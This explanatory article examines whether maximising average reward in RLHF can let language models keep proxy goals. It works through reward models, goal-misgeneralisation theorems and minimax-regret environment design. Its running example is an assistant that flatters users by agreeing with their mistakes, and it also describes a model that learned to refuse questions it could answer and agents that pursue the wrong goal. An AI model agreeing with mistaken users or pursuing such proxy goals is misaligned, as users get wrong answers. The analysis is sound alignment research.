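# Whether maximising expected reward in RLHF could lead language models to pursue proxy goals

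## How preference training works, and what a proxy goal is

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) fine-tunes a language model, a program that writes text piece by piece, so that people like its answers better. It suits tasks for which nobody can write down a scoring rule. Few people could define a good explanation of mortgage interest, for example, but most can pick the better of two. RLHF uses many such choices to build a way of scoring answers, then trains the model to score higher. OpenAI trained ChatGPT this way, and *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) lists Anthropic's Claude and Meta's Llama 3 among the later models trained with RLHF.

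Preference training raises a model's average score over many prompts (the text users type). A model can therefore score almost as high as possible while pursuing a slightly different goal from the one its designers intended, as long as the two goals rarely lead to different answers. AI safety researchers call this different goal a proxy goal. How serious the risk is depends on the details of the training procedure.

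### From comparisons to scores

The standard preference-training procedure comes from InstructGPT, the OpenAI model whose methods ChatGPT inherited. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes how OpenAI built it. The company started with GPT-3, which had learned to continue text from the internet and had no particular tendency to answer questions. It then fine-tuned the model on about 13,000 prompts with example answers by human contractors, to teach it the form of a helpful reply.

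Then about 40 contractors ranked between four and nine answers to each prompt. A ranking of nine answers contains 36 pairwise comparisons, so 33,000 prompts yielded a large number of them. The contractors agreed with one another about 73% of the time, which the researchers thought high for such a complex task, but the rankings were still fairly noisy.

A second network, the reward model, has to turn these choices into numbers. It is itself a language model, altered so that it takes a prompt x and an answer y and puts out a single number r(x, y). The link between numbers and choices is the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons. It assumes that a person who sees answers y₁ and y₂ prefers y₁ with probability

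P(y₁ over y₂ | x) = exp r(x, y₁) / [exp r(x, y₁) + exp r(x, y₂)] = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂))

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z)) squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Equal scores mean a coin toss. A lead of one point means that y₁ wins about 73% of the time, and a lead of three points about 95%. Training adjusts the reward model so that the choices people really made come out as probable. For each comparison between a chosen answer and a rejected one, it minimises

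−log σ(r(x, y_chosen) − r(x, y_rejected)).

The formula uses only the difference between two scores, so adding five points to the score of every answer to one prompt changes no prediction. The comparisons therefore show which of two answers to a prompt is better, and roughly by how much, but a score of 4 on one prompt and 2 on another need not mean that the model handled the first prompt better. OpenAI set the overall zero by convention, shifting all scores so that the contractors' own example answers averaged zero.

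### The objective is an average over prompts

The last step trains the language model using the reward model's scores. The training program draws a prompt at random from a fixed collection (31,000 customer prompts, for InstructGPT), the language model writes an answer, and the reward model scores it. The episode then ends, and the answer has no influence on which prompt comes next. A reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the language model's parameters to make high-scoring answers more probable and low-scoring ones less probable. The answers always come from the current version of the language model, so an answer it never produces never gets a score.

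A model that chased the score without restraint would sooner or later find answers that exploit errors in the reward model. Developers therefore charge it for drifting. Write π(y | x) for the probability that the model gives answer y to prompt x, and π₀ for the model as it stood before this step. The standard objective, which Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, still state in the same form, is to find the π that maximises

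E[r(x, y)] − λ · E[log(π(y | x) / π₀(y | x))]

with x drawn from the training prompts and y from the model's own answers. The second term is the KL penalty (after the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution has moved from another). It is zero when the new model behaves exactly like the old one, and it grows when the new model favours answers that the old one found unlikely. A large λ keeps the model close to its starting point. Lambert reports that most RLHF implementations used such a penalty as of 2026.

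The letter E stands for an average, and it is worth writing out. With N training prompts x₁ to x_N, the quantity to maximise is

(1/N) · Σᵢ E[r(xᵢ, y) − λ log(π(y | xᵢ) / π₀(y | xᵢ))]

where the remaining E averages only over the model's answers to prompt xᵢ. Every prompt carries the same weight, 1/N. If 310 of InstructGPT's 31,000 prompts were of some special kind, they would together carry 1% of the weight, and even total failure on them could lower the average reward by no more than 1% of the range of scores. No part of the formula looks at the worst prompt. Liu and colleagues make a related complaint about safety limits that constrain only the expected harm of a model's outputs: very safe answers can offset rare harmful ones.

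### Proxy goals, distinguishing prompts and regret

Suppose an assistant's designers want it to give correct answers, and every user who asks a question also says what they believe. One user says they think water boils at a lower temperature up a mountain, which is true, and asks whether that is right. Users are mostly right about such things, so an assistant that simply agrees with them will mostly be correct too. Correctness is the intended goal, and agreement is a proxy goal because it calls for the same answer in most training situations and a different one only when the user is wrong, for instance when someone believes that water boils at a *higher* temperature up a mountain.

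*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma et al., 2022) attributes a goal to a model when its behaviour in some setting amounts to doing a certain task well. The model does not need to represent the goal internally or want to reach it. In this sense, an assistant's behaviour can fit both the goal of being correct and the goal of agreeing with users. As long as every user is right, its behaviour cannot show which of the two it pursues.

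A distinguishing prompt is one on which following the proxy goal gives a worse answer by the intended goal. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) gives the exact definition for games, where a level plays the part of the prompt. A level is non-distinguishing if every way of playing that is best for the proxy goal is also best for the intended goal. It is distinguishing if some way of playing that is best for the proxy scores more than a chosen margin C below the best possible score on the intended goal. The definition is deliberately one-sided, because what matters is whether training on the level could ever discourage the proxy. Training on a non-distinguishing level cannot, since a model that pursues the proxy perfectly also gets the highest possible score on the intended goal there.

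Because of the word "some", a prompt is also possibly distinguishing if the user asks a question without stating a belief. There is no belief to agree with, so right and wrong answers are equally agreeable, and a model could satisfy the proxy perfectly while answering either correctly or incorrectly. In the running example every user states a belief, so the distinguishing prompts are exactly those with a mistaken user.

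Regret puts a number on the damage. It is the best expected reward achievable in a situation minus the expected reward the model achieves there. For a single prompt and a single answer, and leaving the KL penalty aside, the best a model could do is to give the top-scoring answer every time, so the regret of model π on prompt x is

G(π; x) = max over y of r(x, y) − E[r(x, y)]

with the average taken over the model's own answers. Let a correct answer earn 1 and an incorrect one 0. When the user is right, the agreeing assistant earns 1 and its regret is 0. When the user is wrong it earns 0, although it could have earned 1, so its regret is 1. An assistant that corrects mistaken users half the time has a regret of 0.5 on those prompts.

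A model can earn a low reward without having high regret. If a prompt is so obscure that no answer can earn more than 0.2, a model that earns 0.2 has no regret. Subtracting the model's reward from the best achievable reward also removes the arbitrary zero of the Bradley–Terry scores, because both rewards are for the same prompt. Abdel Sadek and colleagues show that average regret over a fixed set of levels equals the best possible average reward minus the model's average reward, so minimising average regret is the same as maximising average reward. Using regret changes the objective only when training minimises the maximum regret instead of the average.

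### The agent that ran past the coin

The first experimental demonstrations of a learned proxy goal came from video games. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent on CoinRun, a platform game in which the agent starts at the left, dodges enemies and obstacles, and earns its only reward, 10 points, for reaching a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers then put it in random places, the agent still ran and jumped competently, but it generally ignored the coin and carried on to the end of the level.

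An agent that runs through a level will often bump into the coin by accident, so the success rate can mislead. In a follow-up experiment, *CoinRun* (2023), a standard agent got the moved coin in 59.13% of levels, compared with 55.50% for a baseline agent. The standard agent's small lead may reflect only greater skill at avoiding monsters and lava.

Langosco and colleagues also examined what the agent had learned instead of "get the coin". Their training method uses two components, one that chooses actions and one (the critic) that estimates how much reward is still to come. The presence of a coin made no discernible difference to the critic's estimates, which were highest at the wall that ends each level. When the researchers made that wall permeable, the agent ran straight through it all 114 times it got there. So the critic had learned to associate reward with the wall, and the component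 that chooses actions had learned to move right rather than to get the coin.

In every level of the original training set, "get the coin" and "go right" would have earned the same reward, so the agent learned whichever was easier. When just 2% of training levels had randomly placed coins, the agent went for the coin far more reliably. The problem was harder to fix in a maze, where the same researchers trained an agent to find a piece of cheese. They varied the cheese's position within a region in one corner, and the agent kept relying on the corner until the region was quite large. The number of training situations needed to separate the intended goal from the proxy seems to vary by task. These were also small networks trained from scratch, whereas RLHF starts with a language model that already knows a great deal.

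### A wrong goal or a wrong reward

The CoinRun agent is a case of goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent competently pursues the wrong goal in new situations even though the training reward was correct. In reward misspecification, the reward itself is faulty and scores some bad answers above good ones. Langosco and colleagues distinguish the two by applying the training reward to the bad behaviour. If the behaviour scores well, the reward was misspecified. The CoinRun agent gets zero points when it runs past the coin, so the reward was correct and the agent had learned a different goal.

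An assistant might agree with mistaken users for either of two reasons. Suppose the contractors checked the facts and preferred answers that correct a mistaken user, and the reward model learned that preference. If the assistant still agrees with mistaken users after deployment, its goal has misgeneralised. But if the contractors liked agreeable answers, or had no time to check, and the reward model came to score agreement above correction, the assistant is doing what its training rewarded. The two assistants behave alike, but more training on prompts with mistaken users would weaken the misgeneralised goal, whereas under the faulty reward it would strengthen the tendency to agree.

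An assistant may also go along with a false claim about boiling points because it does not know the right answer. Shah and colleagues exclude such cases by requiring that the model be capable of the intended task in the new situation. A natural way to check this is to ask the assistant the same question without the user's opinion. If it answers correctly then, but wrongly when the opinion is included, ignorance is not the explanation.

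Some real cases are hard to classify as either misspecification or goal misgeneralisation. Shah and colleagues list InstructGPT as an example of goal misgeneralisation, with "be informative, even when harmful" as the goal it learned. But OpenAI's researchers report that they prioritised helpfulness over avoiding harm when the two conflicted during training, and put truthfulness and harmlessness first only in the final evaluation. That makes it hard to call the reward correct, so the example looks at least partly like misspecification. Abdel Sadek and colleagues avoid this difficulty by assuming a reliable reward on distinguishing levels, but they acknowledge that in practice rewards may be wrong in these corner cases.

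### What has changed since InstructGPT

Developers now do much more after a model's initial training than OpenAI did in 2022, and RLHF has become one component of this later stage. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) finds that improvements in capability increasingly come from it. Where a program can check the answer, many developers don't use a reward model. A unit test or a theorem prover gives the score instead, as *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) explains, and the field calls this a verifiable reward. The *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) says its developers chose this approach because every training prompt had an unambiguous automatic check and a separate reward model would only have added noise.

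Many tasks have no such check and still rely on preferences, although the judge is often another AI system. Lambert describes both AI feedback in general and rubrics, which are lists of criteria that a model uses to grade answers to a particular prompt. The "answer" has also become longer. In *Synthetic Sandbox for Training Machine Learning Engineering Agents* (2026), it is a whole sequence of actions and observations, possibly dozens of exchanges long, and the usual set-up gives a reward only at the end.

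Despite these changes, training still typically maximises average reward. *Risk-Sensitive RL for Alleviating Exploration Dilemmas in Large Language Models* (2025) argues against this standard practice and proposes a different objective. GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), a common recent algorithm, samples several answers to each prompt, reinforces those that score above the rest of their group, and then averages over prompts much as earlier methods did.

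GRPO compares answers within a group, so the reward gives the model nothing to learn from when they all score the same. *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains* (2026) samples eight answers per prompt and, in its main runs, resamples when all eight tie. Without resampling or a similar measure, if an assistant agreed with a mistaken user in all eight answers, each would score zero and the reward on that prompt would not discourage it from agreeing.

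## The argument that averaging reward can leave a proxy goal in place

A mistake that a model makes on one training prompt in a thousand hardly changes its average reward. Abdel Sadek and colleagues base a theorem on this fact, which is the most exact version of the argument about proxy goals. The theorem concerns situations where the proxy goal and the intended goal call for different behaviour. If the share of training made up of these situations is smaller than the gap between the average reward that training reaches and the best possible average, a model can follow the proxy goal perfectly and still count as nearly optimal.

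### The theorem and its proof

The theorem applies to reinforcement learning on a collection of levels. Let α be the share of training levels that are distinguishing, and β the larger share of levels that are distinguishing after deployment. All other levels are non-distinguishing. C is again the margin in the definition of a distinguishing level, and rewards under both goals run from 0 to 1. Because real training has limited computing power, Abdel Sadek and colleagues assume only that it ends with a model whose average reward is within ε of the best.

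Their Theorem 1 is that if α ≤ ε, at least one model within ε of the best in training follows the proxy goal perfectly in deployment and earns an average reward there on the intended goal that is more than βC below the best possible.

The proof consists of building such a model. On every level, let it play in a way that is best for the proxy goal. On a distinguishing level there may be several such ways, so let it pick one that loses more than C on the intended goal (the definition guarantees that one exists). On a non-distinguishing level the model has no regret, by definition. On a distinguishing level its regret is at most 1, since rewards run from 0 to 1. Averaging over the training levels gives

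training shortfall = α · (average regret on distinguishing levels) + (1 − α) · 0 ≤ α ≤ ε

so the model counts as nearly optimal. In deployment the same sum has different weights:

deployment shortfall = β · (average regret on distinguishing levels) + (1 − β) · 0 > βC.

A similar calculation shows how accurate training would have to be to rule out the proxy. If a model's overall shortfall is at most ε, its average regret on distinguishing levels is at most ε/α. With α = 0.001 and ε = 0.005, this bound is 5, which is uninformative because regret can't exceed 1. For the same α, training would have to get within 0.0001 of the best average to guarantee an average regret of at most 0.1 on those levels.

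### From levels to prompts

The theorem applies to RLHF if we treat each prompt as a level and each answer as a way of playing. Reward models have no fixed scale, so we also have to rescale their scores until the scores of the best and worst answers to any one prompt differ by at most 1.

Suppose one training user in a thousand is mistaken, so α = 0.001, and the assistant always agrees with its users. A good correction gets a reward of 0.95 and agreement with the mistake gets 0.1, so the regret is 0.85 on each of these prompts. Over the whole training set, agreeing with mistaken users lowers the average reward by 0.00085 (the theorem's looser bound is 0.001). If training stops 0.005 short of the best average, agreement with every mistaken user accounts for only about a sixth of the gap. A developer who watched the average reward would struggle to tell this assistant from one that corrects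 every mistaken user but occasionally writes a clumsy sentence.

Now suppose the developer releases the assistant to the public, and half of the questions it receives contain a mistake, so β = 0.5. With C = 0.8, the theorem puts the average shortfall above 0.4, and in this example it is 0.425. The assistant behaves exactly as it did in training, but the questions it gets wrong are now 500 times as common. We chose a figure as high as half because Abdel Sadek and colleagues are mainly interested in cases where α is close to zero and β is close to one. Milder shifts matter too. If 1% of users were mistaken, the average shortfall would be only 0.0085, but each of those users would still get a wrong answer.

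A shortfall of 0.4 is not necessarily harmful. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) point out in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* that comparing a system with the best possible performance cannot distinguish beneficial outcomes from detrimental ones. They propose comparing it instead with the value people would get if nobody deployed the system. Even performance below that baseline need not be catastrophic, as in their example of a robot that knocks over a vase. If the best possible average is 0.95, the agreeing assistant still scores 0.525, which may or may not be better than having no assistant. A mistaken user who would otherwise have looked up the answer is worse off with the assistant. The theorem establishes that a nearly optimal model can be much worse than it should be, but showing that the model does harm requires further facts about the deployment.

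Abdel Sadek and colleagues proved their theorem for levels and ran their experiments on agents in grid mazes, so extending the result to language models trained with RLHF is an inference from their work. Earlier claims about language models are related but do not make this argument. DeepMind (2022) wrote that goal misgeneralisation can occur in any learning system, including few-shot learning, in which a language model learns a task from a few examples in its prompt. According to one reply in the online discussion *How hard was it to find the examples of goal misgeneralization?*, the InstructGPT example involved no coaxing. Neither claim concerns rare prompts or averages, so they do not settle whether the theorem's conditions hold in RLHF.

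### What an exact maximiser would do

The most serious objection to the extension is that exact maximisation would remove the proxy. The average reward has one term for each of the N training prompts, and weighting a term by 1/N does not change which answer earns the most reward. If a model can choose its answer to each prompt independently, it reaches the highest possible average only by giving the highest-reward answer to every prompt. An assistant that agrees with the single mistaken user among 31,000 could still raise its average slightly by correcting that user, so it has not reached the maximum.

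The theorem is consistent with this, because exact maximisation means ε = 0, and then the condition α ≤ ε holds only if training contains no distinguishing situations. Abdel Sadek and colleagues also prove the general fact behind the objection, that when a model can see which level it is on, the best achievable average reward equals the average of the best rewards achievable on each level.

One might hope to rescue the argument with the KL penalty, which might protect old habits on rare prompts. At the exact optimum it does not treat rare prompts differently. For a single prompt x, the part of the RLHF objective to maximise is

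Σ_y π(y | x) · [r(x, y) − λ log(π(y | x) / π₀(y | x))].

Now define a new set of answer probabilities,

π*(y | x) = π₀(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/λ) / Z(x)

where Z(x) = Σ_y π₀(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/λ) makes the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

r(x, y) = λ log(π*(y | x) / π₀(y | x)) + λ log Z(x).

Putting this in place of r(x, y) turns the part to maximise into

λ log Z(x) − λ · KL(π ‖ π*)

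where KL(π ‖ π*) is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the model's answer probabilities and the new ones. The first term does not depend on π. The divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two sets of probabilities are identical, so the best choice for this prompt is π = π*. How often the prompt occurs does not enter into it.

The penalty can preserve a proxy, but it does so on common and rare prompts alike. Suppose a correct answer earns 1, agreement with a mistake earns 0, and the starting model corrects mistaken users 1% of the time. The formula multiplies the odds of a correct answer by exp(1/λ). With λ = 0.1, that factor is about 22,000, and the optimal assistant corrects mistaken users 99.6% of the time. With λ = 0.5, the factor is about 7.4, and the optimal assistant corrects them 7% of the time, even if every user in the training set is mistaken.

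All of this assumes that the model can set its answer to each prompt separately. A real language model produces every answer from one set of parameters, and a change that improves some answers usually alters others. The KL penalty can then discourage improvements on rare prompts after all. Suppose that the only change that makes the assistant correct mistaken users also alters its wording on the other 99.9% of prompts, without raising their reward. The change adds at most 0.001 to average reward. With λ = 0.1, the penalty subtracts about 0.1 times the average divergence on the common prompts. The change can therefore improve the objective only if that divergence is below about 0.01, which is roughly the divergence produced by shifting a 50–50 choice between two answers to 57–43. How far a large network can avoid this by changing its behaviour only on the rare prompts is an open empirical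 question, and the answer probably depends on how recognisable those prompts are.

An exact maximiser is also guaranteed to give the right replies only to prompts in its training set. Most prompts in deployment are new, so the training average doesn't include them. A model that memorised the right reply to a handful of mistaken users could still agree with every other mistaken user. Shared parameters allow what a model learns from one prompt to affect its replies to others, so they can help the intended goal as well as hinder it.

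### How much training rare prompts receive

In finite training, the frequency of a prompt matters a great deal. A run that draws 100,000 prompts with α = 0.0001 contains about ten distinguishing ones, though random sampling could easily make that seven or thirteen. The other 99,990 or so prompts all adjust the same parameters, and the proxy earns full reward on every one of them.

Some of the ten prompts may teach the model nothing, because GRPO needs answers with different rewards. With eight answers per prompt, an assistant that corrects mistaken users 1% of the time has about a 7.7% chance (1 − 0.99⁸) of producing at least one correction. On average, fewer than one of the ten prompts would therefore produce a correction to learn from. If the correction rate stayed at 1% throughout the run, there would be a 45% chance that none of the 80 sampled answers would be a correction, in which case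 no correction would be rewarded.

Training also slows down in proportion to how rare the distinguishing prompts are, at least in a simple model. Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026), in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, treat a language model as a weighted mixture of several fixed ways of responding. The weights are the same for every prompt, and reinforcement learning adjusts only them. They prove that if a way of responding earns less than the highest average training reward, its weight shrinks towards zero.

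Their equations also yield a speed if one applies them to a mixture of just two ways of responding, one that pursues the intended goal (weight w) and one that pursues the proxy (weight 1 − w). Let the proxy lose d on each distinguishing prompt and nothing elsewhere. The difference between their average rewards is then αd, and the logarithm of the odds in favour of the intended goal grows at the rate

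2 · αd · w · (1 − w).

As long as α is above zero, this rate is positive, so unlimited training would eliminate the proxy, as the exact-optimum objection implies. But reducing α from 0.5 to 0.001 makes the same progress take 500 times as long. Progress also begins about 25 times more slowly when the starting weight w is 0.01 than when the two weights are equal, because w · (1 − w) is about 0.01 in the first case and 0.25 in the second.

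When α = 0, the training reward contains nothing about the distinguishing prompts. Barzdukas and colleagues showed what can happen in this case by fine-tuning Gemma 3 1B, a small Google model, on 1,500 example transcripts so that it answered as one of two characters. "Alice" answered multiple-choice questions correctly if they were labelled A and refused if they were labelled B, and "Bob" did the reverse. The questions under the two labels were identical. After reinforcement learning on 480 questions labelled A, the model nearly always answered as Alice. Its accuracy rose from 40% to 63% on questions labelled A and fell from 40% to zero on those labelled B.

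The model had not lost the ability to answer, since the questions were the same. The reward favoured Alice for her performance under label A, and the model also adopted her refusals under label B. However, Barzdukas and colleagues planted both characters deliberately and included no third character who answered everything. They do not expect natural failures to look much like this one. The experiment supports the claim that training reward can select a whole pattern of behaviour, including parts that were never tested in training. It does not show how small a share of label-B questions would have prevented the failure.

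The nearest evidence on that point is encouraging. In *Select and Improve*, Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026) trained Qwen2.5-1.5B, another small language model, on arithmetic in an unfamiliar number system. Some problems asked for the result of a series of operations, and others gave the result and asked for the starting number. The model had learned from examples to work forwards, which suits the first type, and backwards, which suits the second. When 90% of the reinforcement learning problems were of the first type, a model that always worked forwards would have done well on most of them. Yet the trained model reached near-perfect accuracy overall, and it worked backwards about as often as that strategy was suitable.

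However, a tenth of the problems is still a large share. If each of the 500 to 1,000 training steps used 32 prompts, the model met between 1,600 and 3,200 problems of the rarer type, compared with ten distinguishing prompts in the example above. It also began by choosing between the strategies at random, so more than 99% of its groups of eight answers would have contained both. The experiment shows that reinforcement learning can teach a model to use a different behaviour on each type of problem when the rarer type is well represented and the model already often tries the behaviour it requires. Correcting a proxy that the model follows 99% of the time is much harder when the prompts that distinguish it from the intended goal are a thousand times scarcer.

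### Why training stops short

Applying the theorem requires a value for ε, and nobody has a good one for RLHF because the best possible reward on an open-ended prompt is usually unknown. Still, there are reasons to think the gap is often larger than the share of distinguishing prompts. Training with a KL penalty gives up some reward by design. Models also lack some of the skills they need, and optimisation can be slow even when the reward model ranks every answer correctly.

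Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, studied this slowness. Their measure is reward variance, which describes how much the scores differ among the answers that a model is likely to give to a prompt. When nearly all likely answers score the same, small changes in the parameters barely affect the expected reward, and the optimiser has little slope to follow. They prove that the time needed to raise the expected reward by a fixed amount is at least proportional to

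V^(−1/3)

where V is the starting model's reward variance averaged over the training prompts. Accuracy does not appear in the expression. A reward model can put all answers in the right order and still space the likely ones so closely that training crawls.

With rewards of 0 and 1, an assistant that corrects mistaken users 1% of the time has a reward variance of 0.01 · 0.99 = 0.0099 on their prompts, compared with 0.25 for one that corrects them half the time. If RLHF starts from a model that already answers every other user perfectly, the common prompts contribute no variance, and with α = 0.001 the average V is about 0.00001. The minimum training time is then about 29 times as long as it would be with V = 0.25 and everything else in the bound equal. If the common prompts still have high variance, V is larger and the bound is weaker, but the parameters then change mainly in response to prompts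 on which the proxy loses no reward.

The proof assumes exact gradients and infinitely small steps, which no real training run has. Razin and colleagues tested the conclusion on language models with up to 8 billion parameters and found the same link between reward variance and training speed. In some cases, training on a less accurate reward model with more variance gave better results than training on the true reward.

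Missing skills can leave a much larger gap. Krishnamurthy and colleagues also trained models that had learned only one of the two arithmetic strategies. Models that knew both strategies reached at least 95% accuracy, but on the same kind of problems, accuracy levelled off at about 60% for models that could only work forwards and 50% for those that could only work backwards. The reward was 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, so those runs stopped at least 0.35 short of the best average reward. With ε = 0.35, the condition α ≤ ε holds even if a third of all training prompts are distinguishing.

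### Possible models and likely ones

A large ε makes the theorem easier to apply but its conclusion weaker. The models within 0.35 of the best average include many that nobody would expect training to produce. Even with ε = 0.005, the same proof works for failures unrelated to proxy goals. If one training prompt in a thousand contains the word "Tuesday", some nearly optimal model answers every such prompt with gibberish and all others perfectly. Its average shortfall is at most 0.001. No developer worries about this model, even though the average reward rules it out no more firmly than it rules out the agreeing assistant.

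Abdel Sadek and colleagues state that they characterise the possibility of goal misgeneralisation and do not model inductive bias, a learner's tendency to settle on some solutions rather than others. Models that pursue the intended goal everywhere also lie within ε of the best average. Neither the theorem nor the size of ε shows how likely training is to produce one of these models rather than one that pursues a proxy goal. For example, a shortfall of 0.005 might come entirely from hard questions where the user is correct, while the assistant corrects every mistaken user.

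If users are right in 999 prompts out of a thousand, training on those prompts rewards answers that agree with them and can strengthen a general habit of agreeing, whereas it never rewards gibberish on Tuesdays. But training on the same prompts rewards correctness just as much as agreement, so which habit grows depends heavily on what the model already tends to do when RLHF begins. Agreeing with users who are wrong and writing gibberish on Tuesdays both produce high regret on the prompts where they occur. Averaging over all prompts conceals this, so Abdel Sadek and colleagues propose training against the highest regret instead.

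## Training against the highest regret, and its tests in mazes

Abdel Sadek and colleagues propose that developers keep searching for the situations where the model falls furthest short of the reward it could have earned, and train it on those. For the assistant that agrees with everyone, training would then target its regret of 0.85 with each mistaken user, rather than its average regret of 0.00085.

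### The minimax regret objective

The underlying rule comes from statistics, where Leonard Savage proposed it in 1951 for choices in which nobody knows how likely the various circumstances are. For each option, one finds the circumstance in which it falls furthest behind the best available choice, then picks the option whose largest shortfall is smallest. Dennis, Jaques and colleagues (2020) turned this rule into a way of training agents in *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design*. They point out that training on uniformly random levels follows another rule for such choices, Laplace's principle of insufficient reason, which treats all unknown cases as equally likely.

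Write θ for a level and D for a mixture of levels, meaning a list of how probable each level is. The regret of model π on a mixture, G(π; D), is its average regret over the levels in that mixture. The minimax expected regret objective is to find the π that minimises

max over D of G(π; D).

An average can't exceed its largest entry, so the worst mixture for any model contains only its worst level (or several equally bad ones). This is true no matter how common that level was in the original training collection.

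A clumsy assistant that corrects every mistaken user but words all its answers a little awkwardly would lose 0.01 reward on every prompt. Its average regret would be 0.01, compared with 0.00085 for the agreeing assistant, so the agreeing assistant is better by average reward. The clumsy assistant is better by minimax regret, because its highest regret is 0.01 and the agreeing assistant's is 0.85. A flawless assistant would be best under both objectives, so the choice between them matters only because training doesn't produce one.

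### A guarantee that does not depend on rarity

Suppose training ends with a model whose highest regret is within ε of the lowest any model could achieve. Theorem 2 of Abdel Sadek and colleagues states that the model's average reward on the intended goal is then within ε of the best possible, whatever mixture of levels it meets in deployment. The theorem does not involve α or β, and it covers every proxy goal at once.

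The proof is short. Deployment is itself a mixture of levels, so the model's average regret there can't exceed its regret on the worst mixture. By assumption, its regret on the worst mixture is at most ε above the lowest achievable value. That lowest value is zero, because a model that can see which level it is on could play each level in the best possible way. With D* for the deployment mixture,

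deployment shortfall = G(π; D*) ≤ max over D of G(π; D) ≤ 0 + ε.

If the level hides something the model needs to know, the lowest value can be above zero and the guarantee weakens. With ε = 0.005 and α = 0.001, the averaging objective allows an average regret of up to 1 on distinguishing levels, while minimax regret with the same ε limits it to 0.005.

However, the theorem's conclusion follows almost directly from its premise. Since the lowest achievable maximum regret is zero, a model "within ε of the optimum" has regret of at most ε on every level, and therefore on any mixture of levels. Abdel Sadek and colleagues also prove the converse, that any model within ε of the best on every mixture must be within ε of the minimax optimum. Minimax regret is therefore the right target for a developer who can't predict deployment. The theorem doesn't establish whether a training method can reach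 that target, which is much harder than reaching the same ε on average.

Real training also has to find the worst levels, and it may miss them. If the levels it finds give a regret within δ of the true maximum, the bound on the deployment shortfall grows from ε to ε + δ. For the agreeing assistant, a search that never finds a mistaken user gives a regret of zero when the true maximum is 0.85, so δ is 0.85 and the bound guarantees almost nothing.

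### Finding the levels without knowing the proxy

Researchers call the general approach environment design, and they call the program that chooses the training levels the adversary. The adversary needs the reward for the intended goal and an estimate of the best reward a level allows, but it doesn't need a description of the proxy goal.

Suppose an agent, drawn as a mouse in a maze, has learned to run to the top-left corner because the cheese is usually there. Its regret is zero when the cheese is in the corner but high when the cheese is elsewhere, because it then earns nothing when it could have earned a full reward. A program that ranks levels by regret will therefore put the levels with moved cheese at the top, even if no human has noticed the mouse's habit. As training on those levels teaches the mouse to go to the cheese, its regret on them falls and other levels replace them at the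 top. If the mouse had learned a different bad habit, such as hugging the left-hand wall, the same program would have ranked different levels highest.

High regret can come from either a wrong goal or a lack of skill, and the ranking does not separate the two. But it does leave out mazes that no mouse could solve. If walls block every route to the cheese, no mouse could earn anything, so the regret is zero, whereas an adversary that simply sought low rewards would favour such mazes. Dennis and colleagues prove a related result for tasks with a clear line between success and failure. Minimax regret selects a model that succeeds wherever success is possible, provided that such a model exists and that rewards vary less among successes, and among failures, than the gap between the two groups.

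In their own method, the adversary is a neural network that builds levels, and a second agent attempts the same levels as the first. The method estimates regret by how much the second agent outperforms the first. Training a network to build levels is difficult, and later methods mostly search for high-regret levels instead.

### PLR⊥ and ACCEL

Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested two of these later methods. Jiang, Dennis and colleagues (2021), in *Replay-Guided Adversarial Environment Design*, introduced PLR⊥, or robust prioritised level replay. It keeps a buffer of levels (4,096 of them in the maze experiments) with an estimate of the model's regret on each. Each cycle runs as follows:

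1. The program chooses at random between new levels and replay. In the maze experiments it chose new levels about two times in three.
2. If it chose new levels, it draws a batch from a random generator, lets the model play them and estimates the regret on each. High-regret levels enter the buffer and push out those with lower estimates. The model does not learn from this batch.
3. If it chose replay, it picks levels from the buffer, mainly those with high estimated regret, with a slight preference for levels it has not used for a while. The model plays them and learns from the results, and the program updates the estimates.

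PLR⊥ plays new levels without learning from them and trains only on replayed levels. Jiang and colleagues explain that training on random levels pulls the model towards doing well on typical levels rather than on its worst ones. In their analysis, if a share q of the training levels comes straight from the random generator, the model's highest regret can exceed the achievable minimum by as much as 2q times the range of rewards. With q = 0.1 and rewards from 0 to 1, that is 0.2. Setting q to zero, as PLR⊥ does, removes the problem.

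This result holds at a Nash equilibrium, where neither the model nor the adversary could do better by changing only its own behaviour. Training is not guaranteed to reach one.

PLR⊥ can only replay levels that the generator has produced. *Evolving Curricula with Regret-Based Environment Design* (Parker-Holder, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) introduced ACCEL, which also makes new levels by editing old ones. After each round of replay, the program copies the levels it has just used and makes a few small random changes to each copy, such as adding or removing a wall. The model plays the edited copies without learning from them, and those with high estimated regret enter the buffer. This works if small changes to a level usually change its regret only slightly, because one high-regret level can then yield many others.

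In the main experiments, Abdel Sadek and colleagues allowed only edits that did not change a level's type. An edit could move a wall or the mouse's starting point but not the cheese. ACCEL could therefore make more distinguishing levels from those it had already found, but it could not turn an ordinary level into a distinguishing one.

### Two estimates of regret

Both methods require an estimate of regret. The model's own reward is easy to measure by letting it play. The researchers compared two ways to estimate the best reward a level allows.

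The "max-latest" estimate of regret is the highest reward the model has ever earned on a level during training, minus its current average reward there. It can reveal a failure only if the model has sometimes succeeded on that level. Suppose the corner-seeking mouse finds the moved cheese once and then misses it nine times out of ten. Its best reward is about 1 and its current average about 0.1, so the estimate is about 0.9, which is close to the true regret. If the mouse has never found the cheese, both numbers are zero, so the estimate is zero even though the true regret is close to 1.

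The "oracle-latest" estimate uses the true maximum reward, which a separate program calculates. When the only reward is a piece of cheese d steps away, the maximum is 0.999^(d−1), because each step of delay reduces the reward by 0.1%. The program finds d with a standard shortest-path algorithm. This estimate stands in for a better estimator than anyone has for most real tasks.

### The three mazes

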